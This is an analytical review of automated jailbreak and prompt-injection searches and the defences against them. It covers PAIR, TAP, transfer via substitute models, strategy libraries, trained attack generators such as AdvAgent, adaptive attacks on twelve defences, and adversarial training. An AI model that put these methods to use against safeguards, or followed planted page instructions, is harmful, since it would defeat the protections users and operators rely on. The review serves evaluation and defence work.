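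They argue that ordinary refusals help an attacker by showing which prompts need more work. As evidence, they report that PAIR's success rate against a filter rose from 12% in the first step to 100% in the fifth. But this experiment seems to include only attacks that eventually succeeded, so the rate was certain to reach 100%. The experiment also doesn't show how many attacks would have succeeded after five attempts without feedback.

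ProAct runs only when the target refuses, so most users would never see a decoy. Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, did not change, but IFEval contains ordinary requests that a model has little reason to refuse, so it hardly tests for false alarms. The risk falls on users whose harmless questions the model wrongly refuses. A nurse who asks about a dangerous dose might get a fake harmful answer instead of a refusal, which would be more confusing and possibly unsafe. Decoys could also mislead outside researchers who test the model in good faith, because their judges would also count decoys as successful attacks.

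### Discarding weak candidates before the test

An attacker or tester can reduce live queries by checking candidates before sending them. TAP (2023) keeps up to ten prompts at a time and writes four variations of each. A second language model then discards any variation that is no longer a request for the same thing as the original. In the tulip example, it would discard a request for a poem about tulips. TAP sends the rest to the target and keeps the ten prompts with the best replies. It runs for at most ten rounds, so it sends at most 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 queries.

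Mehrotra and colleagues report success on 84% of 50 requests to GPT-4 Turbo, with 22.5 queries on average. Without the check, success fell to 72% and the average rose to 55.4 queries. The check probably helped because off-topic prompts could otherwise fill all ten places, leaving no room for useful ones.

The check moves some of the cost to GPT-4, the evaluator, whose calls aren't included in the query count. Mehrotra and colleagues put the total cost at less than $3 per request on each of the commercial models they priced.

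Checking is more valuable for agents, where each discarded candidate saves a whole rollout. If 5% of candidates work and a rollout costs $0.40, the tester spends $8 per working candidate without a check. A check that costs $0.02, discards half of all candidates and keeps 90% of the working ones lowers this to $4.89. If the check keeps only half of the working ones, it is no better than discarding candidates at random, and the cost rises to $8.80. AutoElicit's inner loop and MUZZLE's single-query test, both from 2026, apply the same idea to agents.

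This kind of check needs little preparation, so the tester loses little when the target changes. But it can't help if almost nothing works on the new target. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, TAP succeeded against GPT-5 mini on at most 2% of the requests in each of the four sets.

### Searching on a substitute

An attacker can also run the whole search on a model they control and send only the successful prompts to the real target. They still have to do all the work of the search, but the target's operator never sees the prompts that failed along the way. The attack then depends on transfer, meaning that prompts that succeed on the attacker's model must also succeed on the target.

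Mehrotra and colleagues took prompts that had succeeded on one model and tried them on others. This table shows how many still worked:

| Model used for the search | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (42 prompts) | 34 | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| Vicuna 13B (49 prompts) | 20 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

Prompts found on GPT-4 Turbo worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4 more often than prompts found on Vicuna did, perhaps because the three OpenAI models are closely related. But 33 of the 42 GPT-4 Turbo prompts also worked on Vicuna and 31 on Google's Gemini Pro, so a substitute doesn't have to come from the same developer. Vicuna is the more realistic substitute for someone avoiding notice because anyone can run it privately, although its prompts transferred less often to most models. The counts may also be too high, because the researchers asked the judge for ten verdicts on each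 transferred prompt and counted it as working if any one was positive.

Even weak transfer can save live queries. Seven of Vicuna's 49 prompts worked on GPT-4, or one success per seven live queries, while TAP's direct search on GPT-4 needed about 32 queries per success. But direct search succeeded on 45 of the 50 requests, compared with only seven for the transferred prompts. A substitute model may be enough if the attacker would accept success on any request, but an attacker with a specific request will probably still have to search against the live target.

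These models are old, but recent work on agents has also found partial transfer. AutoElicit's requests caused harm in 35% to 54% of cases when run on other agents, with three runs per request.

### Storing strategies

A search can also save general lessons instead of finished prompts. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that builds a library of strategies. In a warm-up stage, one model writes prompts without guidance, the target answers, and another model scores the replies. The program then picks two attempts at random. If one scored higher, a language model describes what the better prompt did differently, and the program adds that description to the library.

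The library is indexed by the target's replies. Suppose a weak prompt got the reply "I can't discuss tulips", and asking about spring bulbs in general scored higher. The program stores the second approach under that reply. When the target later replies "I can't discuss roses", the program looks up similar replies and suggests the approaches that raised the score most. The library keeps growing as the system works on new requests.

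The attacker first runs a warm-up, which can use the maximum number of rounds on every request in a training set. Later searches can then start with approaches that have worked before. Liu and colleagues report a success rate of 88.5% on a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and 93.4% after adding seven human-designed strategies. They also report that the library remained effective on other models and sets of requests.

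Random variation in scores could limit this, because some stored strategies may be based on differences that were only luck. A new model may also refuse in different words or for different reasons, in which case the library could suggest approaches that suited the old one. EVA's reusable rules for pop-ups are a more recent version of the idea.

### Training a model to write the attacks

The largest investment is to train a language model to produce attacks directly. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, trained one to write a suffix for any request it receives. Training alternates between searching for good suffixes and teaching the model to imitate them. The search minimises

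*L* = *L*(compliance) + λ × *L*(readability)

The first term is high when the target is unlikely to comply, the second is high when the suffix reads unnaturally, and λ sets the balance between them.

After training, the model writes a suffix in one or two seconds, while earlier methods took 20 minutes to several hours per suffix. This comparison leaves out training time. Training also requires the target's token probabilities, so an attacker who can't get them has to train on an open model and rely on the suffixes transferring to the target.

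*AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar approach to web agents and needs to observe only the agent's actions. The researchers had GPT-4 write ten hidden page texts for each of 240 tasks and tested all 2,400 on the agent. They trained a small model on the texts that worked, then trained it further on the contrast between successes and failures. With GPT-4V as the agent's model, the success rate was 69.5% after the first stage of training and 97.5% after both. An attack succeeded if the agent took one specified wrong action, such as entering the wrong company's name when buying shares.

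Once trained, the model can write an attack for a new task without querying the agent. Suppose a separate search takes 15 tests per task and a prepared attack takes one. The savings then make up for the 2,400 tests after about 171 tasks, provided the target stays the same for that long.

Xu and colleagues also changed the conditions after an attack had succeeded on GPT-4V, to see how many of the successes survived:

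| What changed | Share of earlier successes that still worked |
|---|---|
| The action the attacker wanted | 98.5% |
| The field of the page's code that held the text | 97.0% |
| The position of the text in the page | 71.0% |
| The agent's model, from GPT-4V to Gemini 1.5 | 18.0% |

The success rates behind these averages varied widely by type of site. After the change of position, only 26% of the attacks on finance sites still worked, compared with 82% to 88% on the others. After the change of model, 60% still worked on medical sites, but 8% or fewer did on each of the other types.

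When the researchers trained their generator on feedback from Gemini 1.5 instead, the success rate was 99.8%, so Gemini wasn't a safer target. The original attacks were closely fitted to one model, and attacking another meant collecting new feedback and retraining the generator. Both models are now old, and success rates this high may not hold for current agents.

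## What does a search with a fixed budget show about a defence?

A failed search shows only that one method found no successful attack within one budget. A tester who had tried only Xu and colleagues' transferred attacks might have concluded that Gemini 1.5 was fairly safe, but attacks trained on Gemini itself almost always succeeded. A successful attack does prove that a weakness exists, provided the judge is right and the attack works when repeated.

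Suppose the owner of the garden-shop chatbot strengthens the rule against discussing tulips, and a tester sends 100 random rewordings without a success. If each rewording has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance of 100 failures in a row is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

This probability is 37% when *p* is 1% and about 5% when *p* is 3%. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of such rewordings work. More generally, *n* failures make a success rate above about 3/*n* unlikely. But even at a 1% success rate, someone with 500 tries would have a 99% chance of at least one success.

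The estimate also covers only the kind of rewording that the tester tried. For example, making the same request in Dutch might work every time. A guided search is even harder to interpret, because each test depends on earlier ones and the 3/*n* rule assumes independent tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

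### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues argue that the developers' tests were too easy, because they typically used either a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose search that had a small budget and was not adapted to the defence.

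The researchers used four families of attack, which all repeat the cycle of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating:

- Gradient attacks use the model's weights to choose replacement tokens.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks. The model gets five tries per session and sees the target's output and a score after each one. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each case.
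- Search uses a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggests the mutations.
- Human red-teaming relies on people, whom the researchers recruited through an online competition.

They did not run every attack on every defence. For each one, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work.

| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Search | Above 95% |
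| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injection | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injection | Search | 96% |
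| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Search | 90% to 94% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

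These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers mostly followed each developer's own test procedure. The Data Sentinel figure also differs from the others because it measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's.

A fixed test can miss weaknesses that an adaptive search finds. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on AgentDojo, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Both defences draw attention to the user's request, but this did not help because the search found texts that presented the attacker's task as a necessary part of that request.

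The attackers had some advantages that an outsider might lack. When the search targeted a detector, for example, it received the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. In the reinforcement-learning attacks, the model writing the prompts was given the method section of the defence's paper. These conditions are reasonable for finding weaknesses, but they make the success rates less useful for predicting what an outsider would achieve.

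The study also left out defences such as CaMeL, in which an agent sets its plan before reading any outside text. Planted instructions cannot change that plan, so the attacks would have failed in most of the test scenarios. This design works only for a limited set of tasks, but because the study left it out, the results don't show that every possible defence fails.

### What 800 queries found

The search in this study resembles the quality-diversity systems described earlier. It keeps an archive of candidates sorted by length and diversity. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a selection of past attempts and writes eight new ones. The program tests them on the target, and a critic model grades the results from 1 to 10.

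Nasr and colleagues capped each search at 800 queries, or 100 rounds of eight. Each query here is a full rollout. They used 80 AgentDojo scenarios. These are some of the results for two models:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
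| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 110 |

Without any added defence, the fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini. If it was tried on all 80 scenarios, the 3/*n* rule would put its true success rate below about 4%. The search succeeded on 75% of scenarios, which doesn't contradict that bound because the bound applies only to the fixed attack.

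The medians leave out failed searches. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded on fewer than half of the scenarios, so the median across all searches was above 800 queries, not 73.5.

The researchers conclude that prompting defences gave no improvement over an undefended model. That fits the results on Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. That 28-percentage-point drop over 80 scenarios is larger than chance would usually produce, although single runs of this search vary a lot. The researchers also expect that a larger budget, such as several parallel searches per scenario, would raise the success rate on GPT-5 Mini. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

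More rounds of the same search would probably add little. On a separate set of 29 combinations of task, model and defence, the search succeeded on 69% within 800 queries, and progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200. The researchers suspect that running more searches in parallel would help more than running each one for longer.

### People and automated attackers

More than 500 people took part in the competition, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They wrote texts to plant in an agent's data, watched its reasoning and actions, and tried again. The organisers did not tell them which challenges had a defence.

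At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 combinations, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours people, because up to 500 could try each challenge independently while the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

Some challenges were very hard even for a crowd. In one that used GPT-5, the reported success rate was 0.0% both with and without the Protect AI detector. Because that figure is rounded, some submissions may have worked, but fewer than one in 2,000.

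Automated attackers have probably improved since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models, found successful prompt injections in 84% of test scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. This is the developer's own comparison, and how to interpret it depends on how many tries each side had. But it suggests that a defence that withstood the best automated search of 2025 may fail against a newer one.

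### Does the attacker's cost matter?

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power. They wanted to learn whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that a defence can depend on computational difficulty, as many secure systems do, but only if breaking it would take more computing than current technology can deliver. In their view, a defence that can be broken with a few days of GPU time does not meet that standard.

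One reply is that many attackers won't pay for a few days of GPU time. For example, someone who expected to gain $100 would not spend about $1,500 to evade Chen and colleagues' image detector, even though it can be broken. Nasr and colleagues partly agree: they say detectors can still block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

Testing with unrestricted compute shows whether a determined attacker can get through, which matters most when a single breach would be disastrous, as with an agent that controls a hospital's records. Measuring how much effort an attack takes shows how many attackers are likely to get through and how often. This may matter more to a shop that loses a little money to each of many small frauds.

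The 800-query results also help answer the second question. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely slowed the attacker, raising the median from 13 queries to 14. On GPT-5 Mini, each failed search used 800 queries, so the attacker wasted about 270 queries per success with no defence and 900 with Spotlighting. At the $0.40 per rollout assumed earlier, that waste would rise from $107 to $361 per success. An attacker who gave up after 200 queries would lose only a quarter as much on each failed search and might miss few successes.

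The competition gives a rougher measure. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%, which would deter some people. However, these rates also depend on who took part. In another challenge, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it, although the detector is unlikely to have made the agent easier to fool.

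The cost of a search protects a system less when the attacker can reuse a successful prompt. A comment planted on a web page may reach every agent that reads it, so if a $361 search finds a prompt that works on 1,000 agents, the attacker spends about 36 cents per victim. But a long search on a live service gives the operator more time to notice the similar queries.

### Success rates by number of attempts

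A developer can make the budget explicit by reporting how often attacks succeed within different numbers of attempts. Anthropic does this for prompt injection in some of its system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks at release.

The table combines figures from three accounts of tests on Anthropic's models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 card. Schneier (2026) quotes the rest in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The last column shows the calculated result if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

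| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | If every attempt had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Same model and test | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen-based agent without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
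| Claude Opus 5, same benchmark as Opus 4.8 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The measured rates rise more slowly than the calculation predicts, probably because attacks succeed on the easiest cases first, as they seemed to in SIREN. But a single-attempt rate can still give a false sense of safety, as the rise from 4.7% to 63% on Opus 4.5 shows.

The rate also depends on what the agent is doing, so a single figure for the whole model would hide large differences. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 failed, while attacks on the screen-based agent succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards.

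Opus 5 did best on the Gray Swan benchmark in July 2026. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time on Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from any other developer, and 20.0% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. By the 3/*n* rule, that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.3% on similar scenarios. It is stronger evidence of robustness if the attackers developed their attacks against Opus 5 than if they reused attacks from older models.

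A different search can produce a much higher attack success rate on the same model. Xiong and colleagues breached 24% of their computer-use tasks on Opus 4.8 within ten attempts, compared with 5.5% within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. The tasks differed as well as the attacks, so the search may not explain the whole gap. Still, "within 15 attempts" means little without a description of the attempts, which could be 15 fixed texts or 15 rounds in which the attacker learns from feedback.

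According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, as updated in August 2026, instead gives average success rates per attempt for attacks written by GPT-Red. On Sol, about 0.05% of attempts succeeded when the attacker was the user, and 3.77% when the attacker's instructions were in material that the agent read.

An average success rate of 3.77% per attempt doesn't determine how often an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts. That rate would be 44% if every scenario were equally vulnerable, but about 4% if all the successes came from a few scenarios in which the attack always worked.

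The two tests also rank OpenAI's models differently. In OpenAI's test, the other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, were slightly more robust than Sol, at 3.32% and 2.94%. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Sol was the most robust of the family.

Google has published less about success rates by number of attempts. VentureBeat found none in the card for Gemini 3 or in OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.2. Buyers comparing the three developers therefore have to rely largely on outside tests such as Gray Swan's.

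### Training against an evolving attacker

A model trained only on a fixed set of attacks may learn to recognise those attacks without becoming safer in general. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) showed this in *CODEL* by rewriting 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand. The attacker's goal stayed the same, but the planted text first led the agent through several reasonable steps. The attacks' success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard, a separate guard model.

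The CoDeL system trains an agent against a search that keeps changing. In each round, the search looks for prompt injections that still work on the agent, and the agent then trains on them. Because the agent has improved, the search has to find new injections in the next round.

The search chooses where in the task to plant the text, which method to use and what the text should contain. It scores each option as

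(*s*/*n*) × *d* + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *s* is the number of successes in *n* tests of the option, *N* is the number of tests of the broader option that contains it, and *c* is a constant. The value *d* measures how long the agent carried on normally after reading the planted text before it first served the attacker. It is a fraction of the length of the run. Leaving aside the second term, which favours options with few tests, a method that works 60% of the time with a delay of 0.1 scores 0.06. One that works 30% of the time with a delay of 0.4 scores 0.12, so the search prefers it. This directs training towards attacks whose effects appear late.

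The agent earns one reward for refusing the planted instruction and another for making progress on the user's task. Without the progress reward, it could learn to avoid attacks by abandoning the task. When Yang and colleagues removed that reward, the share of attacked tasks that the agent completed safely fell from 83.1% to 49.2%.

Using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, they cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 36.4% to 4.2%. The agent also completed 77.9% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it, up from 63.2%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate fell from 18.9% to 5.1%. Three other defences had lower attack success rates on that model, but the agent completed far fewer tasks with them.

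Freezing one side at a time shows why a changing attacker is useful. With a fixed set of attacks, the success rate during training fell to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually to zero. But on the test set, 9.7% of attacks succeeded against the agent trained this way, compared with 4.2% for the full system. The zero showed that the agent had learned to resist its training attacks, but not that it was secure. With the agent frozen instead, the search raised the attack success rate from 27.3% to 66.2%.

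Yang and colleagues also tested the agent against attacks it had not seen in training. Two test suites, AutoDojo and ASPI, adapt their injections to the defence. Their injections succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, two to three times the rate of the standard attacks but lower than the rates against the other defences in the comparison. Both suites build on AgentDojo, so the kinds of task were still familiar. A third set of attacks came from CoDeL's own search, so it is a weaker test of unfamiliar attacks.

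It is unclear how CoDeL would perform against a longer search. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign had a success rate of 18.9% on AutoDojo in this study, but the 800-query search succeeded 96% of the time against a larger version of that defence. CoDeL has not been tested against that search, and the experiments used only models with seven or eight billion parameters. Repeating them would be fairly affordable, since one training run takes about 14 hours on eight GPUs and $20 in calls to the attacking model.

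Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to jailbreaks in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. One model acts as both attacker and defender. It rewrites a plain request to get past its own safety training, then answers the rewritten request, and a separate judge scores the exchange. Some of the requests are harmless, and the defender loses points for refusing them. Training updates both roles as they play, which is why the researchers call it online self-play.

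They prove that the defender would be safe against every prompt if training reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose a refusal scores zero and a harmful reply scores below zero. If some prompt still drew a harmful reply, the attacker could keep sending it and keep the defender's score below zero. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so this would not be an equilibrium. In practice, training may never reach equilibrium, and "safe" means safe according to the judge.

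Self-play usually worked better than training on fixed attacks. On adversarial requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, the original 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful replies 74.2% of the time. This fell to 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. On older handwritten jailbreaks, the two kinds of training did about equally well, at 10.4% and 10.6%. The training requests were plain ones from WildJailbreak, so that benchmark was not entirely new to the model.

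Liu and colleagues then ran three adaptive attacks that were not part of the training:

| Attack | Qwen 3B, before and after | Qwen 7B, before and after | Qwen 14B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 29.7%, 14.8% | 30.5%, 18.5% | 21.8%, 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 51.8%, 45.2% | 55.5%, 33.6% | 17.0%, 10.5% |
| X-Teaming | 88%, 62% | 88%, 80% | 76%, 66% |

Success rates fell in every case, so the training carried over to unseen attacks. The gains were smallest overall against X-Teaming, perhaps because it spreads an attack over a whole conversation while the self-play game has only one request and one reply. The table compares the models trained by self-play with the original models, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement would also have come from training on fixed attacks.

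### Automated testing after each change

*NAAMSE* uses evolutionary search to test an agent without training it. A developer could run the test after each update to look for new weaknesses. The system draws on more than 128,000 adversarial prompts and 50,000 harmless ones, grouped by meaning. It usually tries a different group when a prompt scores below 50 out of 100, looks for similar prompts when the score is between 50 and 80, and mutates the prompt when the score is higher.

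The harmless prompts keep the test from rewarding an agent for refusing everything, a common mistake in safety testing. In a trial, an agent that always refused had a failure score of 4.5 on adversarial prompts but 79.9 on harmless ones.

The main experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target and ran each version of the search for ten iterations. The full system's average score was 79.8, compared with 54.8 for mutation alone and 42.9 for exploring the collection without mutation. The researchers take this as evidence that mutation and exploration work best together.

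The evidence is limited because each version was run only once. The averages also exaggerate the difference for a developer who wants to know the worst thing an agent will do. Exploring existing prompts, without mutation, found a severe failure with the maximum score of 100 in the sixth iteration. The full system reached that score in its second iteration, and mutation alone never scored above 80.4.

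Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the mutations and powered the judges, so the judges could share the target's blind spots. Three other models confirmed that the top-scoring prompts were real jailbreaks, which helps rule out false successes but not successes the judges missed. *NAAMSE* acknowledges that the search can find only what its mutations and starting prompts allow, and that two agents with the same score may have different weaknesses. A low score after an update would therefore be a reason to try another kind of search before treating the agent as secure.
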